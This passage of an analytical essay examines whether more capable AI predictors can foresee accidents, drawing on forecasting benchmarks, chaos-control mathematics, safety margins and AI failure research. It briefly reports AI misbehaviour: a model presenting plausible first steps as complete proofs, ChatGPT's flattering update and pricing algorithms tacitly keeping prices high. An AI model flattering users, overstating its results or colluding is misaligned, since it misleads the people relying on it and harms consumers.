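The model would have had a better Brier score if it had assigned every problem a 50% chance of success. Its estimates did contain some information, because it gave a solved problem a higher chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, although nine successes are too few to measure this well. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a complete proof.

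Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. Even if its estimates were right on average across all conjectures, it would have underestimated the difficulty of many that it rated above 50%. The same effect could contribute to accidents, because an AI system that compares thousands of plans and picks the one that looks safest will tend to pick one whose dangers it has underestimated.

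### Questions with no answer yet

Forecasting questions are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answers when the model replies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and almost 40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

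More reasoning doesn't always worsen calibration. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration, which suggests that the training method may matter more than the amount of reasoning.

By mid-2026, specialised systems had become much better forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. In a more recent comparison in September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds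 of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Some of this success relies on corrections made outside the language model. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which also matched superforecasters, combines several independent runs and then statistically adjusts the probabilities to offset the model's known biases. Such an adjustment works only while new questions resemble the old ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether good calibration on well-specified questions extends to vaguer ones about the distant future.

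Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, that year. The misses may be a single mistake repeated across forecasts, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. Alternatively, the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, may fail in a field that changes this fast.

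### Familiar inputs with a new mechanism

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs could work perfectly and still miss the danger of the refrigeration gas. Let $x$ be everything the predictor has measured about an action, and $y$ its consequence. Then

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

An input is unfamiliar when its measurements, $x$, are unusual. But a new mechanism can change $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each outcome $y$ given those measurements, without changing $x$. Any alarm that uses only $x$ will then give the same reading with or without the mechanism.

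Suppose the predictor describes every refrigerant by its weight, boiling point, solubility and lifetime in air. The new gas is ordinary in all four respects but dangerous because it clings to dust, a property nobody has measured. The distance score would be low, and the models in an ensemble trained on the same four properties would all predict that the gas is safe.

The weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones had both problems. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, a simple check of the air pressure could have detected it. When a forecast began with a weak storm that was about to become a strong one, the input looked ordinary, and only the storm's later development was unfamiliar.

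A predictor can also wrongly judge that a case is outside its competence. A refrigerant twice as heavy as any before it might behave exactly as existing chemistry predicts. If the predictor flags every such gas, its users may start to ignore the warnings.

A superhuman predictor could narrow the gap by asking which properties are missing from $x$. For example, since the discovery of the ozone hole, a chemist assessing a new gas would want to know how it behaves on surfaces. This works for mechanisms that resemble past surprises. For other mechanisms, the lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the proof that no general method can verify its own prediction horizon in every environment.

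### Base rates of surprise

A good reply is that a predictor only has to notice that nobody has ever released this substance on such a scale, and to know how often such releases have had effects that no model contained. It doesn't have to recognise the mechanism or find anything odd about the gas. It could then estimate its own ignorance from evidence, much as the Good–Turing method estimates the chance of a new type of failure.

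Suppose that 400 new industrial chemicals went on sale in the past century and 8 of them turned out to have a major effect that nobody had modelled, a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that only 10 of the 400 were both long-lived and released worldwide, and that 3 of those 10 were among the 8. The rate for a gas of that kind is 30%. The predictor has to decide which group the new gas belongs to, and the answer changes the estimate fifteenfold. With only 10 chemicals in the smaller group, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

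Even an estimate of 7% would be far more useful than a confident zero, because it would justify testing the gas much more thoroughly. So the reply refutes the claim that a predictor cannot detect its own blind spots. It is less helpful for identifying the dangerous gas, since ten equally novel gases would all get the same warning. The poor forecasts of AI progress also weaken the reply, because base rates are least reliable when the future stops resembling the past, which is when a predictor would need them most.

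### Testing the reply

The most direct test would use history. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment for long-range forecasting, in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. To test whether a predictor can recognize its limits, they could train a model only on text from before 1920 and describe many later inventions and interventions to it, including harmful ones such as leaded petrol, CFCs and cane toads, and many that proved harmless. The model would estimate the chance that each had a major effect by a mechanism unknown at the time. The most informative cases would be those that looked ordinary to experts of the day.

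Researchers would have to train a model from scratch on only old texts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't reproduce real ignorance. A model trained this way might also reason less well than a modern one, and history contains few surprises as large as the ozone hole.

Simulated worlds would provide more cases. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute already uses the strategy game Freeciv to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it. Researchers could also build 1,000 artificial chemistries and hide a reaction in 100 of them, leaving no trace of it in the data available before release.

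The Brier score would be a poor way to judge the answers, because a predictor that always ruled out a hidden reaction would score 0.10, hardly worse than the 0.09 of one that always gave the correct 10%. The logarithmic score, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened, is a better choice. A predictor that always gave a hidden reaction a one-in-a-thousand chance would average about 0.69, compared with 0.33 for one that always gave 10%.

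A predictor could pass this test by learning the number 10% from earlier rounds, so the researchers should also vary how novel each release is. Hidden reactions might occur in 2% of worlds where the new substance resembles old ones and in 30% where it doesn't. The final round would use artificial ecosystems or economies instead of chemistries. If the predictor's stated chance of a surprise still rose with novelty by about the right amount, that would be good evidence that it can estimate its own ignorance in an unfamiliar field. If its estimates were accurate only for chemistries, it would have learned only how often chemistry is surprising.

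## Whether feedback and safety margins can stand in for prediction

An agent that corrects errors as they appear may need little long-range foresight, just as a driver in fog can steer along a winding road while seeing only the next few metres. If so, a superhuman predictor could avoid some disasters it had failed to predict.

### Speed in place of foresight

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on statistics and AI, argued mainly that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another in a comment on Heninger's pinball article. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but very fast, simple control systems can hold it in place. Gwern also listed ways to get a high pinball score by cheating, and *Hacking Pinball High Scores* gives a longer list.

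Gwern makes a similar point about hurricanes. Someone who can't forecast them months ahead might still steer them later, or change taxes and insurance decades earlier so that fewer people live on the coast. Those changes work whichever storm arrives, but only because everyone already knows that hurricanes hit coasts.

The argument is weaker where Gwern claims that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be very insensitive elsewhere, so a controller can keep it away from the sensitive points. That isn't true of every chaotic system. On Heninger's idealised table, every bounce between the disks multiplies the error at least fivefold.

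### Forecasts that newer forecasts replace

For evidence that control reduces the need for long-range forecasts, Gwern cites a 2021 paper by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen. In a 2018 draft of it, *Prediction*, a decision-maker chooses a quantity $X$ in each period, such as a firm's output. The best choice depends on conditions, $\theta$, that keep changing. The loss in each period is

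$$\tfrac12 (X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2 + \tfrac12\,\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the cost of changing course. Because this cost depends on the square of the change, moving ten units at once costs ten times as much as moving one unit in each of ten periods. Early warning is therefore valuable. But each period also brings new forecasts, so the decision-maker can revise a plan based on an old one.

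The best policy is a weighted average of the old choice and the forecasts:

$$X_{\text{new}} = aX_{\text{old}} + b_0\mu_0 + b_1\mu_1 + b_2\mu_2 + \dots$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the expected value of $\theta$ $t$ periods from now, and each weight $b_t$ is a constant fraction of the one before. Suppose $\alpha$ is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and each period counts 5% less than the one before. The old choice then gets 58% of the weight, the present 19%, the next period 11%, and the forecast for ten periods ahead 0.05%.

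Millner and Heyen conclude that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when changing course is costly and the distant future is very uncertain. If changing course cost nothing, short-range forecasts would be a perfect substitute for long-range ones.

However, the model is a poor guide to accidental disasters because its decision-maker adapts to the world without changing it, can reverse any choice at a price, and always receives forecasts of the quantity that matters. A summary by the American Economic Association contrasts such decisions with those of farmers, who can't switch crops in the middle of a season. Releasing a gas that stays in the air for a century is more like planting a crop than adjusting a firm's output, because it can't be undone quickly.

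### Holding a chaotic system in place

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that tiny pushes can make a chaotic system behave regularly. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating patterns within its motion, but they are unstable, so it never stays on one for long. The method works as follows:

1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of the patterns that it nearly repeats.
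2. Choose the pattern that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that pattern and how it responds to a small change in one adjustable setting.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the pattern by itself.
5. In each cycle, change the setting just enough to bring the system back.

The fish pond from Frigg and colleagues' example shows why small pushes are enough. Under the apprentice's law, $r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$, a pond that is exactly three-quarters full stays that way, but any small departure doubles each week. Let $e_t$ be the departure from three-quarters and $p_t$ the number of fish that a manager adds or removes, as a fraction of the pond's capacity. Then

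$$e_{t+1} = -2e_t - 4e_t^2 + p_t$$

If the manager chooses $p_t = 2e_t$, only the term $-4e_t^2$ remains. A departure of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0004 in a week, and the manager never has to forecast more than one week ahead.

The drawback is the wait in step 4. If the manager can move at most 2% of the pond's capacity each week, control works only when the departure is 0.01 or less. From a random start, the pond takes about 136 weeks on average to come that close. With pushes a tenth as large, the wait is about ten times as long. Ott and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations. They also found that small random disturbances do little harm, but a large one can knock the system off the pattern, and the wait then starts again.

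The method requires only a record of the system's behaviour, not its equations. Within months, other physicists had used it to switch a real system between two patterns at will. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended it to systems with more variables. The original version doesn't directly apply to frictionless systems such as Heninger's table, but *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* describes a version that does.

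This is good evidence that feedback can replace long forecasts, even when nobody knows the exact rules. But the controller has to observe the system first, and nobody has a record of how soil behaves under a new gas. The system is uncontrolled during that observation, so the disaster could happen before control begins.

Some systems change as fast as the equipment can react, so controlling them by feedback requires prediction. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a method for such systems that calculates each push one or more cycles before the system needs it.

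### How late a correction can be

Suppose a departure $x$ from some target grows at rate $\lambda$, and a controller pushes back in proportion to what it measured a time $\tau$ ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

The strength of the push, $k$, must be greater than $\lambda$, or the correction can't keep up. If $k$ is too large, the controller keeps pushing after the departure has gone and drives the system too far the other way. At the borderline, the system swings steadily back and forth at some frequency $\omega$. Substituting $x = \cos \omega t$ gives $\lambda = k\cos\omega\tau$ and $\omega = k\sin\omega\tau$, and dividing the second by the first gives

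$$\frac{\tan \omega\tau}{\omega\tau} = \frac{1}{\lambda\tau}$$

For angles between zero and a right angle, the tangent is larger than the angle, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in this range only if $\lambda\tau < 1$. In that case, any $k$ between $\lambda$ and $\lambda/\cos\omega\tau$ works. If $\lambda\tau$ is 1 or more, no value of $k$ works. The delay must therefore be shorter than about 1.44 times the time the departure takes to double.

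The controller also needs enough information. In each unit of time, the range of possible values of $x$ grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$, and each bit the controller receives can halve that range. The controller must therefore receive more than $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits per unit of time, which is one bit each time the range doubles. According to lecture notes from Caltech, no controller can stabilise a process with random disturbances at or below this rate. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains that the limit depends only on the unstable parts of the system. A more intelligent controller therefore can't lower it.

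Control is possible but poor just above the limit. Suppose each step brings a random disturbance of up to one degree. By the formula in the Caltech notes, a controller that receives one bit per step more than the minimum will still allow occasional departures of at least 2 degrees. If it receives only a tenth of a bit more than the minimum, the departures will reach at least 15 degrees.

Suppose a factory makes the refrigeration gas in a vessel where any departure from the right temperature doubles every two minutes. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per minute, and the controller needs more than half a bit of information per minute.

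- *An automatic valve passes.* It reads a thermometer every second and takes one minute to change the temperature, so $\lambda\tau$ is 0.35. Any strength between about 0.35 and 1.36 per minute keeps the temperature steady.
- *A laboratory fails.* Technicians analyse a sample every five minutes, and their correction takes effect five minutes after each sample. An eight-bit result every five minutes is 1.6 bits per minute, which is enough information. But $\lambda\tau$ is 1.73, so no strength works.

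The limit on delay applies only to simple proportional feedback. The technicians could do better if they calculated what the temperature would be five minutes after each sample and corrected for that. But they would then need a good model, because any error in their estimate grows almost sixfold in five minutes. So a controller with feedback must predict only over the length of the delay, rather than the life of the factory.

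These conditions support Gwern on pinball if the player can push the ball in flight. At a metre per second, a ball takes about 0.05 seconds to travel between disks, so the delay must be below roughly 0.03 seconds. People take about 0.2 seconds to react, but a fast camera and a magnet could respond in time. The vibrating pendulum in *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* doesn't have to meet either condition. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so small departures no longer grow and the motor can run without measurements of them.

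### Dangers that leave time to react

For a disaster, the delay includes the time people need to notice the harm, trace its cause and agree on a response, and the time the response takes to work. Feedback therefore works best against harms that are slow, visible and reversible.

| Harm | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Can feedback correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Days | Users noticed it | OpenAI could restore the old version | Mostly |
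| Ozone loss from CFCs | Decades | Clear once scientists trusted the readings | Slow, because CFCs stay in the air | Partly |
| Cane toads in Australia | Years | Easy to see | No known way to remove them all | No |
| The Castle Bravo explosion | A fraction of a second | Obvious, but too late | None | No |

One great advantage of feedback over forecasting is that nobody has to think of the mechanism in advance. A government that monitors harvests could notice damage from the refrigeration gas without having heard of the reaction on dust. But harvests also vary for other reasons. If the normal variation is about 5% a year and the gas reduces yields by 1% a year, the government would need about 14 harvests to have an 80% chance of detecting the trend. Investigators would then have to work out which of many changes had caused it.

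A superhuman predictor could shorten some of this delay by choosing better things to measure and finding the cause sooner, but a persistent gas would still take just as long to leave the air.

### What a margin buys

An emergency stop can work even when the delay is too long for steady control. Suppose operators notice a departure when its size is $x_0$, and permanent damage begins at size $C$. If the stop takes effect after a time $\tau$, it prevents the damage as long as

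$$x_0\,e^{\lambda\tau} < C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tau < \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{C}{x_0}$$

Suppose operators in the factory notice a departure of 2 degrees, and the vessel fails at 32. The departure doubles every two minutes, so they have eight minutes, and a stop that takes five is quick enough. A vessel that could withstand 64 degrees would give them two more minutes. Each doubling of the margin adds the same amount of time, although it may cost much more than the last. The same logarithmic relationship limits forecasts of chaotic systems.

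Margins can also protect against a mechanism nobody expected, as Hanford's spare fuel tubes did. But choosing a large enough margin requires a rough idea of how large the surprise could be. If an unknown reaction made the temperature double every thirty seconds, the factory's eight minutes would shrink to two. A margin also protects only against particular kinds of failure. A stronger vessel, for example, doesn't stop a gas from harming soil once the gas has left the factory.

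### Small steps and steps that can be undone

*Staged trials* limit how much harm a mistake can do before anyone notices. Suppose the makers of the gas start with one tonne a year and increase production tenfold at each stage until they reach 100,000 tonnes. If they wait two years before each of the five increases, they reach full production after ten years. But if the harm takes thirty years to appear, that is twenty years before the first sign of trouble. Waiting thirty years before each increase would delay full production by 150 years.

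If the damage begins abruptly at some unknown amount, raising production tenfold at each step could take it to as much as ten times that amount. Doubling production instead would take it to at most twice that amount, but would require 17 steps, or 34 years with two-year waits. Both plans assume that the harm will appear within the waiting time and that the world can survive the overshoot. They also have to allow for harms that a small trial can't reveal.

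*Reversible steps* limit how long a mistake lasts. If a gas stays in the air for 100 years on average, about 90% of it will still be there ten years after releases stop, compared with almost none of a gas that lasts one year on average. Chemicals that break down easily often perform worse, because they also tend to be more reactive. HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant now common in car air conditioners, lasts about two weeks in the air but is mildly flammable.

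Removing the cause doesn't always undo the harm. The refrigerant HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which can persist in water for a very long time. If a gas had already wiped out a species of soil bacterium, the species would not return once the gas was gone from the air. Reversing course therefore works only if the damage is still small enough to repair by then.

Such assumptions are easier to justify for a chemical than for a living thing. The amount of gas released limits how much can reach the soil, although a small amount can do great damage if it acts as a catalyst, as chlorine does in the ozone layer. Organisms reproduce, so even a small release can grow into a large population. A trial of a redesigned soil bacterium on one island might seem small and reversible, but it could become a full release if a muddy boot carried the bacterium to the mainland.

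## Whether greater capability shrinks the unforeseeable or moves it

Feedback and safety margins can limit the damage from a surprise, but they don't determine how many surprises occur. On the moving-limit view, more capable AI systems keep taking on newer and harder tasks, so accidents will become rarer overall only if foresight improves faster than their range of action grows.

### Foresight against range of action

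The expected unforeseen harm in a year is

$$H = A \times u \times s$$

where $A$ is the number of consequential actions, $u$ is the chance that an action causes a harm nobody foresaw, and $s$ is the average size of the harms that occur. Suppose a new generation of AI systems cuts $u$ tenfold, but people use it for three times as many actions and the stakes grow fivefold. Then $H$ changes by a factor of $3 \times 5 / 10 = 1.5$. Total harm rises by half, although each action is ten times less likely to go wrong.

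| Case | Chance of unforeseen harm | Number of actions | Size of each harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | ÷ 10 | × 3 | × 5 | × 1.5 |
| Better foresight | ÷ 20 | × 3 | × 5 | × 0.75 |
| Smaller rise in stakes | ÷ 10 | × 3 | × 3 | × 0.9 |
| No extra actions | ÷ 10 | × 1 | × 5 | × 0.5 |
| Fixed range of action | ÷ 10 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.1 |

In the original example, the chance of unforeseen harm would have to fall more than fifteenfold for the total to go down. Small differences also compound. Five generations that each multiply the harm by 1.5 would leave it 7.6 times as large, while five that each multiply it by 0.75 would cut it to about a quarter. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

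A fixed range of action also favours the optimists because a system learns by repeating the same kind of action. Suppose the first action of a new kind has a 1% chance of causing an unforeseen harm, the second a 1/2% chance, the third a 1/3% chance, and so on. A thousand actions of the same kind would then cause about 0.07 such harms on average. Ten actions of each of 100 kinds would cause about 2.9, or 39 times as many. This assumes that experience with one kind of action doesn't help with the next. A superhuman predictor would apply much of what it learned from one kind to others, so the real gap would be smaller.

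The ability to act can also grow more easily than foresight. In a chaotic system, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time, but a company can make ten times as much refrigeration gas by building more factories.

### Forecasts that have improved

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of the unforeseeable shrinking. In 2015, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. But weather forecasters had the advantage of predicting the same atmosphere throughout, and it doesn't react to forecasts.

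In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple tools. They thought much of the remaining error was unavoidable randomness and that people were already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

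ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, as Epoch AI points out. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, AI had probably matched them. One system ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

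According to Hindustan Times, one person built the AI that won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. But he now thinks AI is close to human performance, which he doubted a year earlier.

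Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the professionals by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer round by only 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The reported significance test implies that either team could really have been ahead by about six points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

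Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because a tie is not a meaningful lead and many of the questions were not about geopolitics. But AI caught up quickly enough to make the prediction look risky. If AI stays level with the best people for several years, that would suggest both are near a real limit, whereas if it moves well ahead, human performance was never close to one.

### What the tournaments leave out

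Some of the AI systems' success may come from copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for questions from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that 442 entrants had done worse than those prices by 11 August, and that none, including the superforecasters, had beaten them after a correction for the number of entrants tested. Good Judgment reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The forecasting company FutureSearch made 6% in a few months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, which is some evidence of independent skill, but such a short record could be luck. Either way, an AI system assessing the refrigeration gas would have no market price to copy.

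The makers of the gas also need to forecast how harvests would differ with and without the release, not just whether harvests will fall next year. Astral Codex Ten reports that in late 2026 experts still thought AI systems were behind top superforecasters on such conditional questions, and that the systems had done significantly worse on them in a test about a year earlier. Even a good answer to a conditional question may not identify the cause. If rich countries adopt the gas first and also have better farms, harvests could be higher wherever people use it, even if it damages soil.

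The questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over many years. Tournaments also supply the questions, but accidents often happen because nobody thought to ask the right one, such as whether a gas reacts on dust. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. That could help a great deal, but testing this ability would require identifying the important questions the models missed.

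### Forecasts that change the outcome

As AI forecasts become more accurate, more people will act on them, which can change what happens. Researchers call this performative prediction. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that brings out more voters for the candidate who is behind.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of failure makes some depositors withdraw their money, so each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the true chance. If the published forecast is $f$ per cent, the true chance in per cent is

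$$g(f) = 2 + 0.6f$$

A forecast of 2% makes the true chance 3.2%. But the forecaster can allow for the reaction, as with the cars on the bridge, by publishing the fixed point, where the forecast and the true chance are equal:

$$f = 2 + 0.6f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 5$$

A forecast of 5% is exactly right, but the forecast itself has caused three of those five percentage points.

Suppose the forecaster's excellent record makes depositors trust it more, so that each point in the forecast adds 0.9 points to the true chance of failure. The fixed point moves to 20%. The forecaster is as accurate as before, yet the bank is four times as likely to fail. If the forecaster didn't know that trust had grown and published 5% again, the true chance would be 6.5%.

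A superhuman predictor that understood depositors could avoid this by warning the regulator privately. Public forecasts can also reduce harm, as when a warning about the gas leads to a ban. The depositor example shows only that better forecasting can create a new source of error, and it is unclear how much this happens in practice. The Straits Times quotes a co-founder of Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, who guesses that such forecasts are probably already having a small effect on trading.

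### Capable rivals and new technologies

People and other AI systems also react to what a capable system does. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a weak system gives others little reason to adapt, while a more capable one exploits patterns more aggressively and provokes faster, sharper changes. If so, greater capability would improve a system's foresight but also increase the obstacles to it.

In some research, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating with each other, and in the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices. Both cases show that interacting systems can produce results nobody planned, but neither compares weaker systems with stronger ones, so they don't show that the problem grows with capability. The argument that it does is more convincing for direct competitors. If every trader's predictions improve equally,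 each trader also faces rivals who are harder to predict.

People can adapt by becoming less careful. In one of Trivedi and colleagues' scenarios, radiologists who rely on AI lose practice and catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an early system misses 4% of tumours and doctors find 80% of those, so 0.8% go unnoticed. A better system misses 1%, but doctors now find only 20% of those, so 0.8% still go unnoticed.

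The history of technology offers some evidence that greater capability moves accidents to new areas. The chemists who introduced CFCs knew far more than their predecessors a century earlier, but industry had also gained the power to change the whole atmosphere. Chemists now check new refrigerants for damage to the ozone layer, so they foresee that kind of harm better, but other new products have brought other surprises. There are too few cases of this size to tell whether total unforeseen harm per unit of benefit has risen or fallen.

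### Whether failures become more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models' failures become more random as the models become more capable and their tasks get longer. They divided error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A thermostat that always makes a room 3 degrees too hot has a squared error of 9, all from bias. One that makes it 3 degrees too hot half the time and 3 degrees too cold the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first thermostat and 100% for the second.

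Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models' errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions are often harder, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

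The effect of size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make more random errors on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to approach it reliably.

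Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while accidents become rarer. If total error falls from 10 to 4, with bias falling from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 40% to 75% even though there is less random error. In the Qwen3 tests, larger models performed better overall.

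The study also used models from 2025 and mostly tasks with clear right answers. It did not test why longer reasoning is associated with more random errors. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate if developers train a capable system towards the wrong objective.

An unforeseen harm need not come from random error either. If a model knows nothing about the reaction on dust, it may call the gas harmless every time. In the study's terms, this is bias, even though the model has no wrong goal. Averaging many answers would reduce only random errors, so it would leave this one in place, as with the fifty models that all left out the reaction. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is also usually impractical for actions in the real world, which nobody can reset and repeat.

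### Delaying the first failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could make AI more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
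2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Better foresight could act like the chalk. It might prevent every small accident until AI systems were powerful enough to cause an enormous one.

Suppose AI develops in stages, and the harm from a failure is 1 at the first stage and doubles with each later stage. The table compares weak safety, better safety, and safety that keeps improving, to show how much depends on the first premise.

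| Chance of failure at each stage | Expected harm from the first failure, 5 stages | Expected harm from the first failure, 10 stages | Expected harm from all failures, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 512 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 34 | 51 |
| 5% at first, then 60% lower at each new stage | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

With ten stages, the expected harm from the first failure is about seven times higher with better safety than with weak safety, even though the chance of any failure is only 40%. So the argument can hold even if failure isn't certain.

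If development continues after each failure, better safety reduces the total harm tenfold. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every later one. But a climber who falls must start again from the ground, while AI developers would probably continue from the level they had reached. The argument is strongest if an early, smaller failure would stop development or make it much safer.

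The third row shows how failure can remain unlikely even over infinitely many stages. The chances at successive stages are 5%, 2%, 0.8% and so on, which add up to about 8.3%. The expected harm also stays small, because the chance of failure falls faster than the possible damage grows.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this quickly. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and it requires precision, while causing damage requires only power. They add that if safety and danger stayed roughly balanced, danger would sometimes exceed safety. These are good reasons to expect some minimum chance of failure. But even if that minimum were 1 in 1,000 per stage, the chance of a failure within ten stages would be only about 1%. A failure would become nearly certain only after thousands of stages, and the damage can't keep doubling for that long because the amount that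 can be destroyed is limited.

The argument is still a good objection to safety measures that only postpone failure while AI becomes more powerful, but it is weaker against measures that also limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell.
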